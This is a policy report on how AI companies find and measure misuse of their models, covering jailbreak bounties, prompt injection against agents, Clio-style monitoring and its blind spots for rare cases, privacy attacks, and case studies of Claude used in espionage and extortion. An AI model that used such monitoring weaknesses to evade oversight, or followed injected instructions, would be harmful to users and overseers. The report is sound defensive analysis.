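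Anthropic expected that the public would have access to a highly effective universal jailbreak on at most 10 to 20% of days. If each jailbreak took five days to find and fix, that would allow a new one every 25 to 50 days. The forecast covered only public jailbreaks, and someone who kept one secret could use it for longer.

The programmes that began in 2026 also cover agents and other kinds of misuse. OpenAI (2026) launched its safety bounty in March for risks that don't count as ordinary security flaws. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that make another person's AI agent leak private data. OpenAI accepts a report of this kind only if the attack works at least half the time. This keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but an attack that works one time in ten would still affect about 1,000 people if 10,000 people's agents read the page. A lower threshold would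 make sense for attacks that are easy to repeat.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from that bounty and runs private campaigns for some of them. In July OpenAI (2026) turned its biology campaign into an ongoing programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement doesn't give the number of earlier participants or their findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the higher reward reflects stronger safeguards, too few testers or something else.

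### What bounties leave out

Most AI companies have no programme of this kind. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 40% paid bounties, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. For each type of AI flaw, the table shows how often the policies that named it accepted or excluded it.

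| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden or malicious instructions (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That makes sense in traditional security, where the usual victim is another user or the company itself, but much less sense for misuse. A fraudster can jailbreak a chatbot in their own session and use it to defraud people who may never have used the product.

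Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, while the policies focused on technical flaws. The database reflects news coverage, but the comparison suggests that much bounty money goes to problems other than the harms the public hears about.

Even a bounty with a broad scope would have trouble revealing existing misuse. A tester who gets weapons advice from a model proves that the model can give it, but doesn't learn whether anyone else has asked for it. If a member of an online forum sees fraudsters exchanging tips on using a chatbot to write to their victims, the chatbot's maker would want to know. But the chatbot may just be writing persuasive messages, as it was designed to do, which would leave no flaw to reproduce. Anthropic, for one, pays no security bounty for a report too vague to reproduce.

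Bounties can still help a company find misuse indirectly. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers over the testers' sessions to see how many testers they would catch. This is a rare chance to measure how well monitoring works, because the company knows that these users are trying to get past its safeguards. If monitoring flagged 80 of 100 successful testers, it would probably miss about 20% of similar misusers. The share it misses in practice could well be higher, since testers have permission and little reason to hide.

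### Could a company pay for observations?

The closest precedent is a form that Anthropic opened to the public in May 2025. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invites reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people come across on social media and other public forums, but it does not mention payment for these reports. Anthropic already pays for similar observations through its contracts with the firms that watch black markets. A bounty would open this work to people no company would think to hire.

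Bias bounties are a second precedent. Longpre and colleagues mention one that Twitter ran on its image-cropping algorithm and another that the group Queer in AI ran. Both show that a bounty can cover a social harm as well as a security flaw. But participants looked for bias by testing a system themselves, so these bounties also paid people to demonstrate problems.

A red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON came closer to solving the problem of proof. Participants submitted statistical evidence of a model's failures, and an independent panel settled disputes over whether reports were valid. A bounty for observations would need similar judges, because a company has an interest in deciding that a troubling pattern isn't proof of a problem.

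It would also need a defence against fraud. Someone could open an account, misuse a chatbot, then report the misuse to claim the reward. A company could reduce this risk by paying only if its records show that several unconnected accounts had misused the chatbot in the same way before the report arrived, and that its staff did not already know. The informant would need to supply only enough detail, such as dates or samples of text, for the company to find the accounts.

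These conditions would suit organised fraud, where outsiders can see the forums and the company can see the accounts. They would work badly for private harms, such as a child becoming dependent on a chatbot. A parent who notices this has only one case, which may be impossible to separate from the child's other troubles, and probably wants help more than a reward. Nobody appears to have tested a paid scheme like this on a large scale. A small trial limited to fraud would be a sensible start, since the company would need to do little more than search its records to rule out a false report.

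### Standard reports and legal protection

In 2025 a group led by the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre proposed standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for the people who look for them, and a way to share information about flaws among companies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes similar recommendations. It suggests that a central body could send each report to everyone who subscribes to a relevant label. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama models, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

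The first change has advanced furthest. *FLARE-AI*, published in June 2026, presents a single form for sending a report to dozens of AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. Its designers first compared 12 existing systems and found that their forms had 7 to 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Users of the new form state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even for someone who wants to report it, so the form directs users reporting these flaws to the proper authorities. Other users need to fill in only six fields but can complete up to 30. The form accepts incidents as well as flaws, so people can report a harmful use they observed but cannot reproduce.

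Longpre and colleagues developed the form with advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several organisations have agreed to connect their systems to it. The form is still an early version, and its designers have not yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs.

Legal protection has spread more unevenly. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited outside safety research, so researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, in which a company authorises good-faith research and promises not to take legal action over it. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but only 18% of those that didn't.

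HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the safe harbour builds on a US Justice Department policy that had already given security researchers more freedom. A standard text means researchers don't have to interpret a different promise from each company. It applies only once a company adopts it, and only to that company's products. For example, a researcher who tests how an OpenAI agent works with another firm's software must also comply with the other firm's terms.

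### Sharing flaws without spreading them

The third change has progressed the least. The leading developers voluntarily agreed to exchange information, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when the same flaw could affect several models. A tester who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to warn the other companies directly.

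Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most software bounties, because a published jailbreak for biological weapons could help an attacker within minutes, and the company may need weeks to repair a fundamental weakness. There is less reason for secrecy after the repair, and never a good reason to withhold basic results. A company can safely publish how many people took part, how long they worked, how many succeeded and how quickly it fixed what they found. Anthropic published much of this in 2025.

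Companies also need a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity, which it is developing with other companies and hopes governments will use. Staff score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, which staff can raise but not lower.

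A jailbreak's severity rating depends on when companies assess it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, when nothing else could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. Today it would rate 0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A rating is therefore likely to go out of date, and companies that share one should include the date and the tools they compared the jailbreak with.

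### An extortionist who claimed bounties

Criminals can use bounties too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money to keep it private. The attacker claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. They also appeared to copy bounty reports in bulk to learn about particular targets.

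The attacker is the only source for the payments, and Anthropic does not say that it confirmed them. If the claim is true, the $7,000 probably mattered less to the attacker than the cover, because a company that receives a polite report through its bounty program may assume that the sender is honest and that the break-in was only a test.

Identity checks would deter some criminals, but would also exclude honest researchers who need anonymity. Only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports. Companies could instead search their records for earlier use of a flaw before paying the person who reported it. That would make it harder for an extortionist to pass as a researcher, and could also reveal whether anyone else had used the flaw.

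## What can an AI company learn from its usage records?

A company can search its records for a known flaw because its staff know what to look for. To find uses that nobody predicted, someone would have to read the conversations. Users of a large chatbot send millions of messages a day, too many for people to read, so AI companies now use models to read them. This works well for finding common uses, including some kinds of organised abuse, but it can easily miss a single dangerous conversation.

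### How Clio sorts conversations

The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. Extract attributes. A small model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Ordinary software records simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
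2. Group similar conversations. A program turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into k groups around k central points.
3. Describe the groups. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description.
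4. Order the groups. The model sorts thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Explore. Analysts browse the groups on a map or tree, and can colour them by language, growth or how often safety classifiers flagged them.

In one example from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, a user wanted a caption for a video about marketing for small businesses. Clio put the conversation in a group about social media captions, under broader headings for social media content and digital marketing. Nobody had to create a category for captions beforehand, so the same process can reveal a harmful use that no one at the company had imagined.

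Analyzing conversations this way is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. At that rate, 100 million would cost about $49,000, although long sessions with coding agents would cost more than the short chats assumed in the estimate.

To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio matched 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of chats about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. The researchers think Claude's tendency to avoid such subjects explains part of the gap, because it affected both the summaries and the quality of the test chats. They also checked 200 summaries of real conversations by hand and judged 96% accurate. Most of the errors were in summaries of long conversations that covered several topics.

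These are good results for common uses. But the average topic in the main test had nearly 1,000 conversations, so the test could not show whether Clio would detect a use that appears in one conversation in a million.

### Privacy layers, and when Anthropic removes them

When Anthropic studies usage for research, it protects privacy in four ways. It instructs the model that summarises each conversation to leave out private details. It discards any group of conversations that is too small or comes from too few accounts. It also instructs the model that describes the groups to omit private information, and another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still reveals some. In a test on 5,000 conversations, information that could identify a person, a small group of people or an organisation appeared in about 10% of the conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and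 none of the group descriptions.

Safety investigations have fewer protections. Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final check, and can trace the results to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff may see them. Anthropic has a good reason to loosen the rules, since a minimum group size could hide a fraud run from three accounts, and staff need to identify an account to close it. But the privacy tests are therefore weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects users in a safety investigation.

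### What Anthropic found in 2024

Clio was most useful for finding patterns across many accounts. In one case, a large group of conversations came from different accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found that the accounts were working together to produce spam. In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic also found accounts reselling access to Claude. It removed the accounts in all three cases.

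Anthropic keeps the number of groups secret because abusers could use it to estimate how much they could do before their conversations formed a group of their own. Tamkin and colleagues do not say how long any of these accounts had been active, so the detection delay is unknown.

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected surprises. After releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, it examined conversations involving this ability, and used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. Before that year's US elections, a model picked out conversations about American politics, and staff reviewed groups of them. Most of the election activity that staff stopped was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

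Clio can also show where other safeguards fail. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The classifiers had flagged only 60% of the conversations in a group where users asked for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group where users wanted unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They had also wrongly flagged résumés, programming questions about security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

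Claude may have refused the rest of the requests, so the low percentages do not mean that it complied with them. The comparison also treats one model's ratings as correct. Even so, it gave Anthropic specific weaknesses to fix, which a single accuracy figure for the classifiers would not have done.

### Why a single extreme case disappears

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish a user's intentions, show what happens after a conversation, or prove that a harmful use is absent. Someone can also spread a dangerous project across several companies' models. The most serious limit for safety is that Clio, which finds patterns across many conversations, is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

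The third step shows why. The model that describes a group reads only 50 of its summaries. If one conversation in a group of 1,000 is dangerous, the model has a 95% chance of not reading its summary. With five, the chance that it reads none of them is still about 77%. Even if it reads one, its instructions are to describe what most of the group has in common.

Sampling makes this worse. If 100 out of 100 million conversations are dangerous, a random sample of 1 million will contain one of them on average. A company can reduce this problem by running Clio on conversations that a classifier has already flagged, but Clio then can't find any that the classifier missed.

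### The base-rate problem

A classifier examines each conversation separately, so it can catch an isolated case. But if dangerous conversations are rare enough, even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100 million conversations are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 99 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones.

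| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | About 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 99,900,000 |

If p is the share of conversations that are dangerous, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

In this example, about one in every 1,000 alarms is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 8,300 hours, a week's work for roughly 210 people. A classifier that caught every dangerous conversation would add only one more true alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would eliminate 90,000 checks.

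*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found the same problem in tests of real detectors, programs that try to recognise when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector scored well on a standard measure of accuracy, but it gave about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the agents' runs were attacks. If only one run in 1,000 were an attack, it would give about 250 false alerts for every true one.

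A company can improve these odds by narrowing the search. Suppose staff first select 1 million conversations about microbiology, including 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. The same classifier would raise 89 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about one in 12 alarms would be real.

In practice the odds would probably be worse, because harmless microbiology questions look more like dangerous ones than recipes do. The detector of hijacked agents wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary runs but 39% of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. If the false alarm rate in the example similarly tripled, one alarm in 35 would be real. Narrowing the search also requires staff to know which subject to choose, so it helps little against a danger nobody has thought of.

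False alarms also distort estimates of how common a harm is. In the original example, a company that counted every alarm as a dangerous conversation would overestimate their number by a factor of about 1,000. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that for rare violations, the relative error is roughly the false alarm rate divided by the share of conversations that are violations, so false alarms matter far more than missed cases. The company could subtract the false alarms it expects, but only if it knew their rate very precisely. If the true rate were 0.101% instead of 0.1%, there would be 1,000 extra false alarms, ten times the number of dangerous conversations.

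If the same classifier looked for a harm present in 1% of conversations, about 91% of its alarms would be real. Usage records are therefore much better for measuring a widespread harm than for finding a handful of attackers. Anthropic has begun to use them this way. According to the newsletter theslowai, it searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that people were handing their decisions over to Claude. The risk was roughly eight times as high in personal matters, such as relationships and health, as in technical tasks.

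### What outside researchers could see in 2026

Until recently, only a company's own staff could use its records to answer such questions. Outsiders could read what the company published or study public collections such as WildChat, where casual and creative uses are more common than in Claude's traffic. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude: a Stanford University lab that studies language technology, an Oxford University lab that studies how people process information, and METR.

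Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and their sizes, not the conversations themselves. Their contracts let Anthropic review the work for accuracy and for anything that could compromise user privacy, reveal confidential business information, or help people break its rules. The researchers were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

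| Group | Question | Early finding |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How do people work with Claude? | Over half of conversations handed Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo |
| Oxford | How do people feel while using Claude? | People were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed |
| METR | How much time do coding agents save? | Newer models seem to save more time |

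Stanford's result is relevant to safety, although none of these studies set out to find dangerous uses. People were most likely to bring Claude consequential work when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. A company that had assumed people use chatbots mainly for low-stakes tasks would have a reason to test legal and financial advice more thoroughly.

The studies also found violations of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic told the researchers about most of them and passed the data to its safety team. It altered or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the share affected in each study.

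| Group | Categories altered or removed | Conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic explained each change to the researchers. It was right not to publish working methods of evasion, but new ways around safeguards are what safety researchers would most want to study. A government testing institute could receive these categories in confidence, so that someone outside the company could judge how serious they were.

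The pilot was also slow. The partnerships began in February, and Anthropic published its account in August, when two of the three groups were still finishing their reports. That pace suits research on lasting changes in how people use AI, but it is too slow for detecting a new danger. Sampling doesn't have to cause such delays, since Anthropic (2026) now examines a sample of conversations every day for its economic research. Most of the work in the pilot went into designing questions, checking privacy and reviewing results.

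### Badly worded questions produce false harms

Claude answers the researchers' questions for every conversation, even if the conversation contains nothing relevant, and more data would not have solved this problem. Anthropic gives the example of a study of users' attitudes to running, in which Claude might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still.

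This matters most when the question is about harm. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each of 250,000 conversations and do not allow the answer "nothing", they will get 250,000 faults. Claude also tends to describe minor problems in severe terms. For example, it may call agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". The instructions for naming groups add to this bias because they slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

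Nobody could check the answers against the conversations, so the researchers first tried their questions on WildChat. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations. Anthropic removed all results from one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that bad wording had distorted them.

Anthropic therefore warns against using these groups to measure how often a harm occurs. Two runs on the same data will produce different groups, and about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics but go into only one group. Anthropic recommends measuring a harm with a classifier that has fixed categories, then using Clio's groups to understand what each category contains. The 2024 tests that found 94% accuracy covered only conversation topics, so that figure does not apply to the pilot's questions about emotions or Claude's behaviour.

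### What other companies study

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have built similar systems, but their published research is mostly about economics and health.

*Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) examined about 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. The system used in the study removes personal details, summarises and groups the interactions, discards groups with fewer than ten users, and matches the rest to official lists of occupations and daily activities. The study found, for example, that people ask about government services almost 20 times as often as expected from the time they spend on them.

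Google's filters strip out health information before the analysis begins. This protects users, but it could remove the details that would reveal a medical harm. A search for such harms would need different filters and stricter limits on who could see the results.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that OpenAI removes personal details from conversations, sorts them with five classifiers that have up to 333 fixed labels each, and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Fixed labels make it easier to compare one month with the next, but a use that nobody anticipated ends up in the nearest category or a leftover one. Microsoft has used a method much closer to Clio's to study health conversations with its Copilot chatbot.

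OpenAI also publishes regular figures on how people use ChatGPT, under the name OpenAI Signals. In June 2026, it invited outside researchers to propose studies using its tools and data (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI chooses which proposals to accept, and the programme covers only the economic effects of AI, so a study of whether ChatGPT worsens delusions would probably not qualify.

### Privacy objections

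Annamalai and colleagues make the strongest technical case against relying on Clio's privacy layers. They built their own copy of Clio and mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. They then acted as an attacker who plants chats designed to make the copy reveal a particular person's illness.

When the copy ran on Claude models, an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could name the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from those facts alone. Across four families of models, the attacker confidently extracted an illness from 163 group descriptions, and the model meant to catch private information flagged none of them. In a larger test with 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack on the Claude version still exposed 2% of the targets.

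Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it announces a study's dates only afterwards and planted chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results. They identified no one, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover an attacker who plants chats, and that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance.

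Sampling helps protect users. If a study used 250,000 out of 100 million conversations, each conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of being included, and the attacker would have to plant about 400 times as many chats as in the experiment. The risk to any one user is therefore probably small. It will grow if more outsiders help design studies, so future audits should include this kind of attack.

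A mathematical guarantee called differential privacy would give stronger protection. It adds random noise so that including or leaving out any one conversation barely changes the results. Formally, for any two sets of conversations D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results S:

P[result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[result from D′ is in S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, one conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. *Urania* (2025) and *SHIP* (2026) describe systems like Clio that offer this guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with ε = 25, which is far too high to guarantee much privacy in theory. Even so, when both systems ran on Claude models, the attacker's confident answers were right only 48% of the time for Urania, compared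 with 100% for Clio. But Urania covers fewer topics and loses useful detail. Kairouz also helped to design Urania, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

Differential privacy works well for published statistics. But it keeps any single conversation from noticeably changing the results, so the results can't reveal a single dangerous one. To find one, a company must at some point let a person or a program look at individual users.

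A broader objection is that people tell chatbots things they would not tell a stranger. In the base-rate example, staff would have to open about 100,000 harmless conversations to find 99 dangerous ones. Each false alarm wastes work and intrudes on someone's privacy, and some of these people will have been discussing an illness, a crime against them or a novel. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio could weaken users' trust even if it never leaks anything. If people in difficulty stop confiding in a chatbot, the company also loses its best chance of noticing that the chatbot is harming them.

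More automation could make monitoring less intrusive. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system meant to detect abuse across several sessions without letting its staff see the customer's prompts, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026). But if staff can't read the flagged conversations, they will find it harder to recognise false alarms, and innocent customers may find it harder to prove they were wrongly flagged.

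### Who chooses the questions?

A company that controls its usage records also decides which harms to look for in them. Tamkin and colleagues say that competition discourages companies from publishing usage data, because rivals could use it to learn about their customers. A company has even less reason to investigate whether its most loyal users are becoming dependent on its product, since evidence that they are could hurt its sales and help people who sue it.

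Anthropic's pilot loosened this control, but the company still chose three groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis, and made the final decision on what data to share. That was reasonable for a first attempt, and it went further than the other companies' programmes. But a researcher whom Anthropic distrusted could not have asked a question.

An AI regulator modelled on the FDA's Sentinel system could require every large developer to answer the same few questions each quarter, so it would not depend on this kind of goodwill. Claude's answers about running show that the regulator would need to test the questions' wording first and always allow the answer "nothing notable". It could also require companies to have people check a random sample of the answers against the original conversations, with users' consent, and report the error rate with the results.

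## How quickly are deliberate misusers caught?

Anthropic and OpenAI employ investigators who look for spies, fraudsters and propagandists trying to go unnoticed among their users, and both companies publish accounts of what they find. The investigators catch serious misuse, sometimes before it has hurt anyone, but the companies seldom publish the dates needed to work out how long detection took. In the few cases with known timing, the misuse had gone on for weeks or months before the companies caught it, while some break-ins took about three hours to carry out.

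### What the companies disclose

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. In September 2026 Anthropic published a much longer report on misuse it had stopped since December 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a fraud network in Cambodia, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers several more scams and propaganda campaigns.

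The table lists 12 of their cases. An API key is a password that lets software use a model, and the key's owner is charged for that use.

| Case | Activity began | First lead | Company recognised it | Action | Known harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state espionage (Anthropic) | Not disclosed | Sustained activity triggered detection | Mid-September 2025 | Bans during a ten-day investigation, warnings to victims | About 30 targets, a handful of successful break-ins |
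| Extortionists linked to ShinyHunters (Anthropic) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Bans, contact with victims and authorities | One stolen API key used for about three weeks, over a terabyte of data taken from one company |
| Lone hacktivist (Anthropic) | Not disclosed, but active in spring 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Stopped, details not disclosed | Access to at least 14 organisations in a campaign that ran for a month on stolen keys |
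| Russian drone swarm software (Anthropic) | Mid-May 2026 | Internal investigation | Not disclosed, August 2026 at the latest | Bans | Software tested on real hardware, no combat use reported |
| False claims before Moldova's election (Anthropic) | By September 2025 | Internal detection | Not disclosed | Ban, apparently in December 2025 or later | Claims spread before the vote |
| About 70 fake news sites (Anthropic) | Mid-2025 | Ongoing investigation | Unclear, but signs date from 11 September 2025 | Ban, apparently in December 2025 or later | At least 8,913 articles, little sign of real readers |
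| Russian propaganda on Central African radio (Anthropic) | Not disclosed | Tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner | Not disclosed | Account removed | Daily broadcasts |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya (Anthropic) | Not disclosed | Tip from OpenAI | Not disclosed | Account removed | No real audience found |
| Fake dating apps (Anthropic) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | April 2026 | Bans, details shared with other companies | At least 25,000 people deceived in two weeks |
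| Cambodian scam network (OpenAI) | Not disclosed | Tip from WhatsApp | Not disclosed | Bans in 2026, details shared with companies and authorities | Possibly hundreds of targets, total losses unknown |
| Fake dating agency for Indonesian men (OpenAI) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Bans | Possibly hundreds of victims a month |
| Pro-Russian articles about Africa (OpenAI) | Not disclosed | Tip from Meta | Not disclosed | Ban | Articles placed on African news sites |

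None of these cases has exact dates for both the first misuse and its recognition, so the detection delay has only rough limits, and only in a few cases. The Russian developers began work on their drone software in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic stopped them by the end of August, at most three and a half months later.

A former editor-in-chief of a Russian state news outlet, who used Claude to write articles, spread false claims about Moldova's president before the country's election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers only misuse that the company stopped from December 2025 on, so the ban apparently came at least two months after the election, too late to affect the vote.

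The figures for stolen keys are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic does not disclose why the use ended after three weeks in one case and a month in the other. Its investigators may have noticed the misuse, or the owners may have seen an unusual bill and cancelled their keys.

The delay before public disclosure is easier to calculate. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage in mid-September 2025 and told the public about two months later, on 13 November. It published the later cases on 10 September 2026, up to nine months after stopping them. Some victims, authorities and other companies heard sooner.

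Companies could often work out the date of the first misuse from their own records, but they may fear that publishing it would show attackers how long they can expect to go uncaught. Publishing the median time from first misuse to detection across all the year's cases would avoid this, and outsiders would learn more from it than from a dozen detailed case reports without dates.

### Who notices first

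Outside tips led Anthropic to two of the nine propaganda campaigns in its September report. Anthropic credits its own detection or investigations for the other seven, but usually does not say whether a classifier or a person spotted the first sign. It does not say what first led it to any of the cyberattacks.

Tips are useful because each company sees a different part of an operation. Anthropic may see people planning a propaganda campaign but loses sight of it once they start posting, while a social media company usually sees only the posts. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI could see scammers translating messages, inventing romantic partners and forging passports, but could not confirm whether anyone had paid them. WhatsApp was closer to the victims because the scammers contacted people there.

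The Kenyan tip came from OpenAI, which told Anthropic about people who had apparently returned to OpenAI's products after an earlier ban. Anthropic then found related activity on Claude. Without the tip, people banned by one company might simply have moved to the other.

Investigators can also work backwards from what misusers publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a self-described expert community with copied academic work and an index that ranked Russia favourably.

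Journalists and researchers sometimes know about a misuser years before an AI company does. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. It linked the account to a surveillance company whose products the journalism network Forbidden Stories had exposed in February 2023. AI companies could search their records for organisations named in such investigations, much as banks check customers against sanctions lists. This would catch only misusers who carelessly reveal who they are, but many do. For example, several Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but then named their employers in conversations with Claude.

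### Three hours to break in, three weeks to be noticed

A delay of a few weeks can be harmless or disastrous, depending on how fast the misuse does damage. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, attackers used a single stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

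The Chinese espionage campaign moved at a similar speed. In examples from Anthropic's full report, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. The human operators spent 7 to 30 minutes on the two stages combined. Claude's results also included passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its work, which probably slowed them down.

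An attacker who needed three hours for each break-in, and never stopped or failed, could complete 168 in three weeks. If the AI company caught the attacker after one day, the total would be eight, and to prevent even the first break-in, it would have to catch the attacker within three hours.

Real attackers fail often and are much slower overall. The hacktivist tried 42 targets and got into at least 14, or about one every two days over the month. At that rate, detection after a week would have spared ten or eleven of them. Faster investigations are therefore very valuable, but protecting the first victim takes a safeguard that blocks the request itself.

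Investigators have more time to stop other harms. A romance scammer has to win someone's trust before asking for large sums, so a ban in the first week could prevent most of the losses. Anthropic caught the Gulf surveillance system at the pilot stage and found no evidence that its builders had moved on to later stages, such as infiltrating private groups. The 70 fake news sites ran for months, but hardly anyone seems to have read them. For these uses, detection within a few weeks may be fast enough.

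Stolen API keys make misuse harder to detect quickly, because it appears under a legitimate customer's name. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. The company can't simply ban the customer, so it has to separate the two sets of requests, cancel the key and warn the owner, who may have other stolen passwords to replace. Owners could help by setting spending limits and checking their usage, since they know far better than the AI company what their software should be doing.

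### When the alarm is right but the intent is unclear

False alarms waste investigators' time, and even a correct alarm can leave them unsure what to do, as in five biology cases in Anthropic's report.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work might help scientists develop vaccines but might also produce a more dangerous virus. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute.

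After the classifier caught the request, an investigation found that it had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The investigation did not establish what the scientists wanted the virus for. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers in any of the five cases intended harm, and it withheld their names because identifying them could put them at risk.

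The other cases were no clearer:

| Research | What Claude did | Why the purpose was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu in mammals | Helped plan studies and analyse data over several weeks | The results could help detect a natural pandemic strain or create one |
| Viruses related to smallpox | Drafted a full grant application in about an hour | Knowing how to weaken a virus can also help someone strengthen it |
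| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue and a program for designing new molecules | The same methods could produce painkillers or paralysing agents |
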